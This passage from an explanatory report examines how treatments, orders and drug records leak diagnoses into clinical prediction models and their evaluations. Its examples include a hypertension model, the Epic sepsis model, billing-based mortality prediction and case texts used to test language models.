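The leak raises the score less if many treated patients never receive a diagnosis code, because the model rates them as high risk but they count as negatives. If 180 of the 900 negatives took the drug instead of 18, the average for the treated cases would fall from 0.99 to 0.90. This may be one reason the Maine model did no better than 0.744 among older people, who are the most likely to be on these drugs.

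### New codes for old disease

Removing treated patients would still leave some cases that are not new, because many people have a disease that no doctor has noticed. Jeong and colleagues call the time before a disease is recorded "recognition delay". UK Biobank tested everyone's blood on enrolment, so the researchers could check whether people with a new diagnosis had been free of the disease when the study began.

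The analysis covered participants who had no diagnosis code for diabetes, did not report having it and took no drugs for it. Of those who received their first diagnosis or diabetes prescription in the year after enrolment, 48 per cent already had blood sugar in the diabetes range at enrolment, and another 26 per cent were just below it. For anaemia, 29 per cent of the first-year cases were already in the disease range. For about half of its positive cases, a model that predicts diabetes codes one year ahead is therefore detecting existing disease rather than forecasting its onset, though this can still be very useful.

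The table gives more detail on Jeong and colleagues' comparison of models trained on recorded diagnoses with models trained on the enrolment blood tests, using the same inputs. The figures show how many disease-range results doctors would find among people with no record of the disease by testing the 10 per cent with the highest scores from each model.

| Condition | Found per 1,000 tested, model trained on records | Found per 1,000 tested, model trained on blood tests | Difference |
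|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 15.2 | 20.5 | 26% fewer |
| Reduced kidney function | 13.2 | 17.1 | 23% fewer |
| Anaemia | 64.7 | 91.6 | 29% fewer |

These percentages overstate the effect of the label, because the two models also trained on different people, the first on everyone and the second only on people with no record of the disease. When Jeong and colleagues kept the training population the same and added the people with disease-range blood tests to the recorded cases, the model trained on records alone found 8 to 20 per cent fewer cases than the model with the fuller label. A single abnormal blood test is also not a diagnosis. Of 23 people who were in the diabetes range at enrolment and still had no record of the disease when retested a few years later, only 10 were still in the range. But stricter thresholds, which should exclude most borderline results, widened the gap to 32 per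 cent for diabetes and 48 per cent for anaemia.

Judging models by later diagnoses can hide the problem. For anaemia, the model trained on blood tests had an AUROC of 0.710 for disease present at enrolment, compared with 0.628 for a model trained on diagnoses in the following five years. When Jeong and colleagues scored both models on those later diagnoses, the order reversed, with 0.634 for the first and 0.696 for the second. Anyone choosing between them on later diagnoses would therefore have picked the model that was worse at detecting anaemia present at enrolment.

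Drugs could have caused part of the gap, because Jeong and colleagues counted prescriptions for glucose-lowering drugs and iron as evidence of disease. They repeated the analysis without any medication evidence in the disease definitions, and the gap hardly changed, at 24 per cent for diabetes and 29 per cent for anaemia. The models still had prescriptions among their inputs, so this check does not show how much they relied on them.

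In a closer test, they started with models that lacked the detailed history of medical codes and also removed 48 inputs that summarised healthcare use, including GP contacts and prescriptions. The gap between the models trained on blood tests and those trained on records narrowed from 20 to 8 per cent for diabetes, from 18 to 13 per cent for kidney function and from 25 to 11 per cent for anaemia, mainly because the models trained on blood tests got worse. For diabetes, the model trained on blood tests found 19.4 cases per 1,000 with these inputs and 17.6 without them. The model trained on records found 15.5 with them and 16.2 without, so these inputs helped only the first model.

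A likely reason is that people with diagnosed diabetes see their GP often and collect repeat prescriptions because of the diagnosis. A model trained on diagnoses learns that pattern, which is missing in people with undiagnosed diabetes. A model trained on blood tests from undiagnosed people can learn how the same inputs relate to diabetes before a diagnosis. So prescription data are not necessarily a bad input for finding undiagnosed disease. Much of the problem comes from combining them with a label that also depends on seeing a doctor.

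### When drugs help define the label

Counting a drug in a patient's record as evidence of a disease helps find patients whose doctors forgot to enter the diagnosis code, but the prediction becomes circular if the same drug is also an input to the model.

In the earlier example of 10,000 emergency patients, 600 of the patients on metformin had diabetes and 45 did not. If the label is "diabetes code or metformin", those 45 become positive cases, and everyone on metformin counts as having diabetes. The probability of the label given the drug rises from 93 to 100 per cent, but the AUROC of metformin alone rises only from 0.80 to 0.81, so it barely reveals the problem. Worse, those 45 patients were the only examples from which the model could have learned that metformin does not always mean diabetes.

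Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *CardioMeta*, measured how much label-defining inputs of this kind can add by training models on a national American health survey to identify diabetes, hypertension and cardiovascular disease. They counted people as having diabetes if they reported a diagnosis, took diabetes drugs or had high blood sugar, and defined hypertension the same way, using blood-pressure drugs and readings. In the main analysis they removed the items that defined each disease from that disease's inputs, and in a second analysis they put them back.

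CardioMeta, the paper's own model, had an average AUROC of 0.839 across the three diseases with the reduced inputs and 0.899 with the full inputs. All seven models tested both ways improved with the full inputs, by between 0.06 and 0.07. CardioMeta came first with the reduced inputs, but two standard tree-based models, LightGBM (0.902) and CatBoost (0.900), overtook it with the full ones. The differences at the top are well within the margin of error, but a benchmark that ranked models by their full-input scores would have put LightGBM first.

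An AUROC of 0.90 is oddly low for a model whose inputs are supposed to include the items that define the label. A tree-based model with every blood-pressure reading and blood-pressure drug could reconstruct most of the hypertension label exactly. The full inputs may have lacked some of the defining items, such as the survey question about earlier diagnoses. If so, adding them would inflate the score further.

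Hossain and colleagues removed blood sugar, blood pressure and disease history along with the drugs, so the difference of 0.06 cannot be attributed to the drugs alone. The table shows what each of these comparisons changed.

| Comparison | What changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Jeong and colleagues, records or blood tests as the label | The label and the people used for training | 23 to 29% fewer cases found with records |
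| Jeong and colleagues, no medication evidence | Drugs removed from the label, but not from the inputs | 24 and 29% fewer cases found with records |
| Jeong and colleagues, no healthcare-use inputs | GP contacts, prescriptions and other signs of healthcare use removed from the inputs | Gap narrows to 8 to 13% |
| Hossain and colleagues, reduced or full inputs | Drugs, blood sugar, blood pressure and disease history removed from the inputs | Average AUROC 0.839 instead of 0.899 |

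The second comparison isolates drugs in the label. None of the four isolates drugs as inputs, which is what the Maine case calls for.

A label can be circular even when no drugs are involved. In a Tanzanian study, *Machine learning for risk stratification of hypertensive disorders of pregnancy*, blood pressure was both the main input and part of the definition of the outcome. The paper acknowledges the leak and says that its high scores do not represent the prediction of future disease. It instead presents the model as a screening tool that could identify persistently raised blood pressure from infrequent and unreliable readings.

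Using drug records only to define the label avoids this circularity. *Machine Learning Prediction of Incident Hypertension in Australian Men* started with 13,519 men who were free of hypertension in 2014 and counted a man as a new case if a pharmacy later dispensed blood-pressure drugs to him. The AUROC over ten years was 0.77, within the range of the models that preceded the Maine model. But measures of how much the men used healthcare were among the strongest predictors, so the model partly predicts who will get treatment.

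### Excluding treated patients

The most direct way to fix the Maine model would be to exclude people who were already on blood-pressure drugs. Epidemiologists routinely do this with a washout period, a period before the index date in which a patient must have no sign of the disease or its treatment. For research on people starting blood-pressure treatment, a standard definition in OHDSI's *Cohort definitions* requires at least 365 days of earlier records and no earlier blood-pressure drug at any time. A prediction study could apply the same rule at its index date.

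A washout works only if the records go back far enough. National e-prescribing in Slovenia began in 2016, and Poličar and colleagues found that many estimated treatment starts clustered near that date, which suggests the patients were already on treatment when the data began. Someone studying new disease in 2016 would count these patients as new cases. Starting the study a year or two later would give long-term prescriptions time to appear in the records.

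Excluding every patient on a relevant drug also removes some who belong in the study. A patient who takes a blood-pressure drug for angina can still develop hypertension later, and this could apply to up to 13 per cent of the treated patients in *Performance Scores in General Practice*. A researcher could keep patients whose records give another reason for the drug, but this risks including some who have both conditions.

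Deleting the drugs from the inputs while keeping the patients is a weaker fix. It makes the treated patients harder to recognise, but they still count as new cases, and recognising them still raises the model's AUROC. The model could identify them by their frequent appointments or by other drugs that people with hypertension tend to take. After Hossain and colleagues removed blood-pressure drugs and readings from their hypertension inputs, other medication and disease history remained among the most influential groups of inputs.

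Excluding patients with a known disease still leaves those who have it but haven't been diagnosed or treated. Jeong and colleagues excluded everyone with a diabetes drug, code or self-reported diagnosis, yet 48 per cent of first-year cases were already in the diabetes range at the start. Excluding treated patients removes the leak through drugs, but confirming that the remaining patients are free of the disease requires a measurement at the index time, such as a blood test or blood-pressure reading.

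The standard tests of timing do not cover this. *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction* reviewed 169 studies and found that 122 identified existing kidney disease, while only 46 clearly predicted a future outcome. To count as future-oriented, a study needed an index time, inputs from no later than that time, a later outcome and a defined prediction period. The Maine model would meet all of these conditions. The review also has a category for new disease, which requires participants to be free of the disease at the start, and the Maine study may not meet that condition.

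### Leaving a gap before the diagnosis

Another common fix is to discard the records from the last few months before diagnosis. The model then cannot use the tests and drugs that doctors order while they only suspect the disease.

*A deep learning algorithm to predict risk of pancreatic cancer* reports results with and without such a gap. The model used Danish patients' histories of disease codes to predict pancreatic cancer within three years.

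| Records discarded before diagnosis | AUROC |
|---|---|
| None | 0.879 |
| Last 3 months | 0.843 |
| Last 6 months | 0.829 |
| Last 12 months | 0.827 |

About two-thirds of the total loss came from the last three months. Codes from those months included some that nearly gave away the diagnosis, such as a tumour of the digestive tract. But not all of the loss is leakage, since a growing cancer also causes more symptoms. *Transformer-based deep learning model for the diagnosis of suspected lung cancer* found a similarly steep rise in AUROC when it included the last three months before diagnosis, and again when it included the last month. Its authors could not tell whether this came from bias or from real symptoms, so they discarded the final month as a precaution.

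The Danish inputs contained no drugs. A later study, *Pancreatic cancer risk prediction using deep sequential modeling*, used both diagnoses and medications, and discarded the last three months of each. Its AUROC was 0.763 with medications alone, 0.789 with diagnoses alone and 0.822 with both. Adding medications to diagnoses improved the score by 0.033 even with those months removed, but we can't tell from this comparison how much of the gain came from leakage and how much from legitimate evidence. A diabetes drug, for example, may point to a real risk factor for pancreatic cancer, while a stomach drug prescribed five months before diagnosis may have been a response to the cancer's first symptoms.

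The right gap length depends on how long the disease usually goes unrecorded. *PANCDetect*, another pancreatic cancer model, used gaps of 6 to 60 months and excluded all diagnoses, procedures and medications within them. For hypertension, a short gap may barely reduce leakage. If a patient has taken amlodipine for six years without a hypertension code, discarding the last 12 months still leaves five years of prescriptions.

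A gap counted back from the diagnosis also doesn't match clinical practice, because nobody knows in advance when a diagnosis will come. The alternative is to count forward from the index time and leave out patients diagnosed too soon after it. Figures from Jeong and colleagues suggest how long that gap would need to be for diabetes. Of the people whose diabetes entered the record in the first year, 48 per cent had been in the disease range at enrolment. The share was 29 per cent for those recorded in the second year, 13 per cent in years two to five and 4 per cent in years five to eight. For nearly all cases to be new, researchers would have to ignore several years of diagnoses, and their model would then predict much further ahead than most clinics want.

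### Finding treated patients on purpose

The Maine model could be defended as a useful way of finding existing cases of hypertension rather than predicting new ones. A person who takes lisinopril and has no hypertension code may be missing from disease registers and from reminders for check-ups. Ye and colleagues described their goal at one point as predicting the probability of "receiving a new hypertension diagnosis", and a lisinopril prescription is good evidence for that purpose. Researchers also identify existing cases deliberately. *Development of a Hypertension Electronic Phenotype for Chronic Disease Surveillance* designed rules for recognising hypertension in health records so that public health agencies could estimate how common it is. The treatment start dates that Poličar and colleagues estimated also help to show who has a disease when the diagnoses are incomplete.

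This is a good defence of the task, but not of how Ye and colleagues presented the result. They recommended using the model to find people at high risk and prevent or delay their hypertension, but it is too late to do that for a patient who has had the disease for six years. Completing records and predicting new disease also require different tests. A model for completing records should be checked against a review of patients' charts or their doctors' answers, because a code entered in the following year may only mean that someone recorded an existing disease late. The surveillance study relied on clinicians' judgement and comparison with survey estimates, and it acknowledges that it did not check individual patients' records.

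A model for this task also has to beat the simple rule of listing everyone who takes a blood-pressure drug and has no hypertension code. Machine learning can help more when a drug has several uses, because the rule would then produce many false alarms. For instance, most patients on heart failure drugs in British general practice had no heart failure diagnosis, so a model that could identify which of them had the disease would save doctors a lot of checking.

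## Predicting deterioration from treatments and orders already given

In the Maine study, the drugs that revealed the diagnosis could have been on record for months or years. On a hospital ward, treatments and orders can reveal a diagnosis within an hour, because staff act on a suspicion before anything in the record confirms it.

Suppose a patient becomes confused at 2 p.m. At 2.20 a doctor orders a lactate test, which helps to show whether the organs are getting enough oxygen. At 2.30 she orders a blood culture to look for bacteria, and at 2.45 she orders antibiotics. At 3.30 the patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis. A model that raises an alarm at 3 p.m. is 30 minutes early according to the label, but the doctor ordered the first test 40 minutes before the alarm.

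Yang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut*, distinguish this problem from using information from the future. The lactate order is already in the record when the model makes its prediction, but if a hospital wants a warning before its doctors notice anything, the order may not have been placed yet.

### The Epic sepsis model

The most closely studied example is a sepsis model sold by Epic Systems, whose medical record software many American hospitals use. The first version was a logistic regression that scored every inpatient from 0 to 100 every 20 minutes. According to Yang and colleagues, Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83, but an outside test on 38,455 hospitalisations found 0.63.

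Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers behind that test, gave part of the explanation in Michigan Medicine's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic had set the onset of sepsis at the moment a clinician intervened, such as by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. Antibiotics were also among the model's inputs, so Epic had trained it to predict clinicians' orders partly from clinicians' orders. In the test, the model also rarely found patients whom doctors had missed. Of 2,552 patients with sepsis, it identified 183 (7 per cent) who had not received antibiotics promptly, Healthcare Innovation reported.

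In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) asked how well the model predicted sepsis before staff had begun to act. They used 77,582 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan from 2018 to 2020, of which 3,766 (4.9 per cent) met one of two official American definitions of sepsis. They treated four kinds of order as signs that staff suspected sepsis: antibiotics, intravenous fluids, lactate tests and blood cultures. In 84.8 per cent of the sepsis cases, at least one of these orders came before the patient met the criteria. The lactate test came first in 47 per cent of cases, antibiotics in 24 per cent and blood cultures in 20 per cent.

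For each hospitalisation, they took the highest score the model had given before a certain cut-off, and then moved the cut-off earlier.

| Scores counted | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Whole stay, including after sepsis began | 0.87 |
| Before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 |
| Also before any order for fluids | 0.61 |
| Also before any order for antibiotics or fluids | 0.55 |
| Also before any blood culture | 0.53 |
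| Also before any lactate test or blood culture | 0.49 |
| Before the criteria and before all four kinds of order | 0.47 |

The 0.87 has no practical meaning because it includes scores from patients who already had sepsis. The fall from 0.62 to 0.47 matters more. When only scores from before any order were counted, 5 per cent of the patients flagged at the hospital's alarm threshold went on to develop sepsis. Flagging patients at random would have worked about as well, since 4.9 per cent of all patients developed it. The model also caught only 20 per cent of sepsis cases before any order, compared with 38 per cent by the time patients met the criteria.

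The score fell to 0.49 when Kamran and colleagues removed everything after the first diagnostic order, but only to 0.55 when they removed everything after the first treatment order. If the leak came mainly through antibiotics, which were a direct input, the antibiotic cut-off should have lowered the score more. The researchers suggest that the model was benefiting from the doctors' intuition, which shows up as soon as a doctor orders a test.

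Timing is another possible explanation. At least three-quarters of the lactate orders came before the patient met the criteria, whereas more than a quarter of the antibiotic orders came over 50 minutes afterwards. An antibiotic cut-off therefore leaves many patients' scores unchanged. A fluid cut-off does too, because staff ordered fluids for only 29 per cent of the sepsis cases, usually around onset or later. The small drop for fluids therefore does not show that fluid orders are safe to use as an input.

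### How much of the fall is leakage

A model that scores patients earlier also has less data, whether or not it relies on orders. The records of patients with sepsis held a median of 22 laboratory and medication orders when staff placed the first order, and 79 by the time the patients met the criteria. The patients were probably also less ill at the earlier point.

To separate these effects, Kamran and colleagues built a control model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but no orders. Its AUROC was 0.60 for predictions made before patients met the criteria and 0.51 for those made before the first order. This drop of 0.09 is about three-fifths of the Epic model's drop of 0.15. The remaining 0.06 is a rough estimate of how much the orders raised the Epic model's AUROC.

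That estimate could be too low, because the control may also have had a small leak. Yang and colleagues point out that a worried team takes more measurements, so vital signs can reflect some of the same suspicion. The estimate could also be too high, since the two models differed in ways other than their use of orders. Kamran and colleagues also grouped the sepsis cases by how many orders their records held at the first sign of treatment. In every group, the Epic model did worse before that first sign than before patients met the sepsis criteria, though the gap was smaller in groups with more orders.

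An AUROC of 0.47 is also odd in itself, because it means that patients who were about to develop sepsis tended to score slightly lower than the others. This may be because the evaluation used each patient's highest score. Half of the patients with sepsis met the criteria within five hours of admission, so their highest score came from a few hours of predictions at most. Half of the patients without sepsis stayed for 86 hours or longer. If the model scored them for most of that time, they had far more opportunities to get a high score by chance. The control model had the same disadvantage.

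The model still failed as an early warning at that hospital because it could not pick out septic patients before staff acted, whether the cause was leakage, sparse records or both. But the control suggests that copying doctors accounts for less than half of the drop, although the study is often taken as proof that the model did nothing else. Jenna Wiens, who led the work, was more careful in the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection*, saying that she and her colleagues "suspect" the data encode clinicians' suspicion.

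### Epic's response and the second version

In response, an Epic spokesperson told Becker's Hospital Review that hospitals using the model had reduced the odds of dying from sepsis by 44 per cent and had given antibiotics about 40 minutes sooner, without using more of them. An alert could bring these benefits even if it always came after the first order. In the example above, an alarm at 2.25 would come after the lactate test but could still get the antibiotics started earlier.

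The 44 per cent figure is weak evidence, though. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) report in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* that it comes from a before-and-after comparison that identified sepsis from billing codes. If the alerts made staff more aware of sepsis, staff may have recorded milder cases, which would lower the death rate even if nobody's treatment improved. Kamran and colleagues also cite a study in which the model did not speed up antibiotics.

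Epic had already released a second version by the time this dispute reached the press in 2024. Company documents described in STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms* show that Epic reduced the model's reliance on antibiotic orders, adopted a more widely accepted definition of onset and advised hospitals to train the model on their own data. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports that in August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using version 2, while more than 100 organisations still ran version 1.

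| Test | Model | AUROC before sepsis onset | AUROC before staff acted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kamran and colleagues | Version 1, one hospital | 0.62 | 0.47 |
| Wong and colleagues | Version 2, four health systems | 0.82 to 0.92 | 0.80 to 0.90 |
| Dutta and colleagues | Version 2, one health system | 0.89 | 0.75 before lactate tests; no fall before cultures or antibiotics |

The middle row is the best evidence for the model. When Wong and colleagues moved the cut-off to the first antibiotic, lactate or culture order, in a study of 227,091 hospital visits, the AUROC fell by no more than 0.03 at any site. Version 2 also beat version 1 on the same patients. But version 1 scored between 0.65 and 0.84 before onset in this study, above the 0.62 at Michigan, so some of the difference between the first two rows comes from using different hospitals and a different definition of sepsis.

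The definition affects the test in another way. Both newer studies used Sepsis-3, which requires signs of organ failure together with a suspected infection, and researchers infer the suspicion from a culture and antibiotics. Dutta and colleagues set the onset at the first qualifying culture or antibiotic, so removing the scores after the first culture or antibiotic takes away very little and, as expected, the AUROC did not change. When they used a definition whose onset depends on vital signs and organ failure instead of orders, the same cut-offs lowered the AUROC slightly.

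The lactate result in the last row is harder to interpret. Dutta and colleagues conclude that performance did not fall significantly before clinicians recognised sepsis, which is hard to reconcile with a drop in AUROC from 0.89 to 0.75. However, the area under the precision-recall curve rose from 0.24 to 0.38 at the same cut-off, and that measure tends to rise when positive cases make up a larger share of the group. The lactate analysis may have left out many easily recognised low-risk patients who never had the test, which would lower the AUROC without any leak. Version 2 still includes medication administration among its inputs, so a leak remains possible.

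Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, argue against scoring patients by their highest prediction. At the three hospitals they studied, version 2 reached 0.86 when scored that way. When they compared patients' predictions hour by hour and checked whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the average was 0.62, with 24 false alarms for every true one. Half of the patients without sepsis left within 4.7 hours, so the model had little time to give them a high score, the reverse of the situation at Michigan. These hospitals ran the model without adapting it to their own data. For locally trained versions, Dutta and colleagues found 0.84 for individual predictions over eight hours, and Wong and colleagues found 0.75 to 0.85 over twelve.

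Version 2 therefore probably detects some sepsis before staff act, which version 1 did not do at Michigan. How much it detects this early is uncertain, and many of its alarms are false. With the threshold set to catch 60 per cent of cases, between 13 and 26 per cent of the patients it flagged in the four health systems had sepsis.

### Predicting death from the hospital bill

The sepsis studies remove doctors' actions and test how well the remaining data predict outcomes. In *Machine learning for patient risk stratification*, Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues (2021) instead used almost nothing but those actions. They trained models on 42.9 million American admissions from 973 hospitals, using demographics, details known at admission and the items billed on the first day. A bill for a heart attack might list an electrocardiogram, two tests for heart damage, aspirin and heparin, but the bill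 contains no test results, vital signs or notes.

They compared these models with published ones that used the full record.

| Outcome | AUROC, billing model | AUROC, full-record model |
|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Stay of a week or more | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Readmission within 30 days | 0.71 | 0.77 |

For death, the billing model ranks about 11 per cent of pairs wrongly and the full-record model about 5 per cent, so using the full record seems to have halved the errors. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues nevertheless call the two models' performance close.

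The two sets of models also used different patients, so these figures don't show what the gap would be on the same patients. The full-record models had 216,221 patients from two hospitals, with notes and a complete 24 hours of data after admission. The billing data showed only the calendar day, so for a patient who arrived at 11.30 p.m., the billing model had only half an hour of charges. That would put it at a disadvantage, as would the variety of hospitals, but it had far more admissions to learn from.

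Only part of the score came from doctors' decisions. Models limited to demographics and details known at admission achieved much of the performance, and a charge for a ventilator reflects real lung failure as well as a doctor's judgement. The study shows that a model can reach a high AUROC without using any measurements. It cannot show whether models with full records rely on the orders, which Kamran and colleagues designed their control to test.

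The decision to order a test can predict a patient's outcome better than the result. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues cite earlier work on white blood cell counts, in which patients with an abnormal count were more likely to survive three years than patients with a normal count taken at an unusual hour. Someone who orders a count at 3 a.m., rather than as part of routine morning tests, is worried about the patient. They warn that a model that learns from such orders can mislead doctors at the bedside. If a doctor orders a test because she fears a dangerous condition, and a normal result rules it out, the model will still rate the patient as high-risk and may lead the doctor to look for a problem that isn't there.

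The same order can also mean different things in different patients. Among heart attack patients, a model trained on all admissions did worse than one trained only on those patients. A cardiac test is routine for someone with a known heart attack, but in a patient admitted for a hip operation it suggests something has gone wrong.

### Ventilation as an input

A single treatment can account for much of a model's measured performance. In their letter criticising the Maine hypertension model, Chiavegatto Filho and colleagues described a model that predicted intensive care admission for COVID-19 patients. Its AUROC fell from 0.76 to 0.64 when they removed mechanical ventilation from the inputs. Hospitals normally ventilate patients in intensive care, so a ventilated patient is usually already there or on the way, and predicting that the patient will need intensive care is no use to a bed manager.

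Only part of the 0.12 is leakage, since ventilation is also evidence that the patient's lungs are failing. If the records contained no good measure of breathing, removing ventilation from the model's inputs would remove real evidence along with the leak. But a model meant to warn of intensive care admission has to work on patients who are still breathing on their own, and 0.64 is probably a better estimate of its performance on them.

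Other researchers have adopted this kind of ablation as a precaution. *Time-Updated Prognostic Modeling in ICU Patients with Documented Coma or Unresponsiveness* reports rescoring all its models without respiratory support, because exceptionally high scores can be a sign of leakage. It also reports that randomly shuffling the outcomes lowered the AUROC to about 0.55, and presents this as evidence against leakage. Shuffling can expose faults in how researchers train and test a model, but it can't expose a leak through a treatment, because it breaks the link between the ventilator and the outcome along with every other link.

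A treatment can also reveal that a patient will be fine. Lasko and colleagues describe a common design in which the records of sepsis patients run from admission to the onset of sepsis, and everyone else's run to discharge. Patients usually come off a ventilator late in a stay, so this event appears mostly in the second group. The model learns to associate coming off a ventilator with not getting sepsis, but that association may result from how the researchers cut the records.

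### When the label is itself a treatment

In many deterioration tasks, the model predicts the start of a treatment, such as ventilation or vasopressors (drugs that raise dangerously low blood pressure). Several of the 15 deterioration targets in MDS-ED, an emergency care benchmark, are treatments. Such labels are popular because hospitals record treatments reliably and with a timestamp. But they also mean that the model partly predicts the doctor's decision, since two patients with the same oxygen level may get different treatment depending on who is on duty and whether a bed is free.

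The first requirement is to exclude patients who are already on the treatment. *Representation Before Training* (2026) uses an index time of 24 hours after admission and predicts who will start ventilation in the following day. It excludes anyone ventilated earlier, which leaves 1,153 positive cases among 83,278 hospitalisations. Another of its tasks, predicting who will be in intensive care at hour 48, includes everyone. It has 8,018 positive cases, but only 1,004 patients entered intensive care for the first time on the second day. At least 7,014 of the positives had therefore been there on the first day, and a model can find most of them from the drugs and orders typical of intensive care. The task could still help with planning beds, but it is a poor test of whether a model can predict deterioration.

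A label that depends on a decision, such as transfer to intensive care, can still closely track the patient's condition. In *Benchmarking Early Deterioration Prediction Across Hospital-Rich and MCI-Like Emergency Triage* (2026), models restricted to vital signs lost less accuracy when predicting transfer to intensive care than when predicting death. If transfers depended mainly on habit or free beds, vital signs should have predicted them less well.

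Researchers may also have good reason to use treatments as labels. *A Comparative Analysis of Machine Learning Models for Early Detection* (2023) recommends clinical actions as the marker of suspected infection, and warns that staff may have already seen the infection by the time a fixed-time prediction is made. If the label is the first antibiotic, a correct prediction must come before the antibiotic. *Machine Learning Models for Analysis of Vital Signs Dynamics* takes this approach, using three routine measurements to predict whether a doctor will decide to start antibiotics within four hours. The inputs include no treatments, so the model cannot directly use the doctor's earlier orders.

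However, such a model can only learn what doctors already do. If they overlook a patient's sepsis, the patient counts as healthy, and if they give antibiotics for a viral infection, the patient counts as a case. Singh made the same criticism of Epic's first version, which also had the flaw of using antibiotics as an input.

### Labels that come too late

Sepsis-3 depends on treatment in two ways, although it was meant to be more objective than a single order. Researchers infer suspected infection from cultures and antibiotics, and the organ failure score rises when a patient needs vasopressors. *The Potential of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Prognosis of Sepsis* notes that starting vasopressors strongly influences both the labels and the inputs most useful to models. The diabetes label that counted metformin as proof of diabetes was circular in the same way. Sepsis-3 also excludes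 any patient who does not receive both a culture and antibiotics, however ill he is.

The criteria can also be met well after a doctor would want to act. Weissman, Hubbard and colleagues (2025), in *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge*, described eight real cases of sepsis to 153 clinicians at three medical centres and asked when they would start antibiotics. On average, the clinicians chose to start 7.0 hours before the Sepsis-3 onset (95 per cent confidence interval 5.3 to 8.8 hours). In those cases, a model that perfectly predicted the onset three hours ahead would prompt treatment four hours later than the clinicians' average choice.

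According to *Early Sepsis Detection Using Heterogeneous Structured ICU Data with Explainable Deep Learning*, the 2019 PhysioNet sepsis challenge, a well-known public benchmark, used an onset time based on Sepsis-3 and labeled patients positive from six hours before it. If the survey's average held for those patients, the typical clinician would have wanted antibiotics an hour before the first positive label. By the time a high score counted as correct, the record could already contain the cultures and antibiotics.

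The survey probably overstates the delay on a real ward. All eight cases were sepsis, and clinicians reading a case description in a study of sepsis may be quicker to suspect it than they would be at the end of a night shift. In the Michigan records, clinicians ordered antibiotics a median of only 55 minutes before patients met the criteria, although that study used different definitions of sepsis. The survey also did not measure how many patients without sepsis clinicians would have treated just as early.

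Models that predict death can have the same problem. Whether a patient has died doesn't depend on a doctor's opinion, but doctors often know that death is coming. Albu and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts death at the moment staff disconnect a ventilator, after the family has agreed to stop treatment. They suggest counting palliative care contact or transfer, along with death, as part of the outcome. A prediction then counts as early only if it comes before the decision to stop treatment.

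To test claims that a model detects a change before staff do, Yang and colleagues want a label that does not depend on anyone's orders. Reviewers would read each record as it stood at a given hour, without knowing what happened next, and judge whether the patient had already departed from the expected course. For a patient three days after pancreatic surgery, they would see only the observations, drainage and laboratory results available by 6 a.m. This is slow and expensive, and reviewers will disagree about some patients. Yang and colleagues accept that hospitals could review only a sample.

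### When treatment hides the danger

In the examples so far, treatment records have made a model look better by revealing that a patient is ill. Effective treatment can also make a dangerous condition look safe.

The standard example comes from an American project of the 1990s that trained models to predict which patients with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could treat the low-risk ones at home. One model learned that asthma lowered the risk of death. Doctors knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, so they had sent patients with both straight to intensive care. The treatment worked so well that these patients died less often than others. The researchers noticed the problem because this model consisted of readable rules. They decided against a more accurate neural network, partly because it might have learned similar patterns that nobody could see.

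Suppose that 15 per cent of pneumonia patients with asthma would die on an ordinary ward but only 6 per cent die in intensive care, and that 10 per cent of patients without asthma die on the ward. If nearly all the patients with asthma went to intensive care, the model would correctly learn from the records that they die less often, about 6 per cent of the time compared with 10. A test on new patients from the same hospital would confirm this. But if the hospital used the model to decide who could go home, it would take away the intensive care that had kept the risk for patients with asthma at 6 per cent.

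Removing treatments from the inputs does not fix this problem. Intensive care came after the index time, so it was never an input, and asthma is a legitimate input. Drugs can have the same effect. If nearly everyone with a certain heart rhythm disorder takes a drug that prevents clots, a model may learn that the disorder carries little risk of stroke. It would then badly underestimate the risk for a patient who stops taking the drug.

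Yang and colleagues treat this as a causal problem rather than leakage. They recommend stating that such a prediction assumes the care patients received. If the aim is to change that care, they recommend a study designed to measure the effect of treatment. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues likewise note that any forecast of a patient's outcome assumes a certain standard of care. The pneumonia model was a reasonable forecast under existing care, but the hospitals wanted to use it for a decision that would have changed that care.

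A successful sepsis alert creates the same difficulty. If the alert leads to early antibiotics that prevent organ failure, the patient never meets the Sepsis-3 criteria, and the alert counts as a false alarm. Wong and colleagues, who tested version 2 while it was sending alerts to staff, warn of the opposite bias, since an alert may prompt the culture and antibiotics that help qualify a patient as a recorded case. They found no significant change in how often sepsis was recorded after the hospitals switched to version 2. But all four health systems had already been using version 1 alerts, so the comparison does not rule out either bias.

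## Treatment clues in the case texts given to language models

Researchers usually test large language models, the kind of software behind chatbots, on written descriptions of patients rather than on tables of codes and orders. The model reads a case, names a diagnosis and scores a point if the answer matches the recorded one. Most of these descriptions come from discharge summaries, which doctors write when a patient leaves hospital, or from journal case reports about individual patients, so the writer already knew the diagnosis.

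To turn such a document into a test, benchmark makers typically take the part that describes the illness, remove the diagnosis and check that the disease's name no longer appears. Some have a language model rewrite the text first. But a history written afterwards often continues past the point when the diagnosis was still in doubt. *Diagnosing Before the Answer* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "started on heparin for possible NSTEMI given ST depressions and troponin 0.08". Deleting "NSTEMI", a type of heart attack, still leaves a drug against blood clots and two abnormal test results. Some drugs reveal more than heparin does. Levothyroxine is mainly used to treat hypothyroidism, so a history that mentions starting it strongly suggests that diagnosis even after the word "hypothyroidism" is deleted.

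### How much the later text helps

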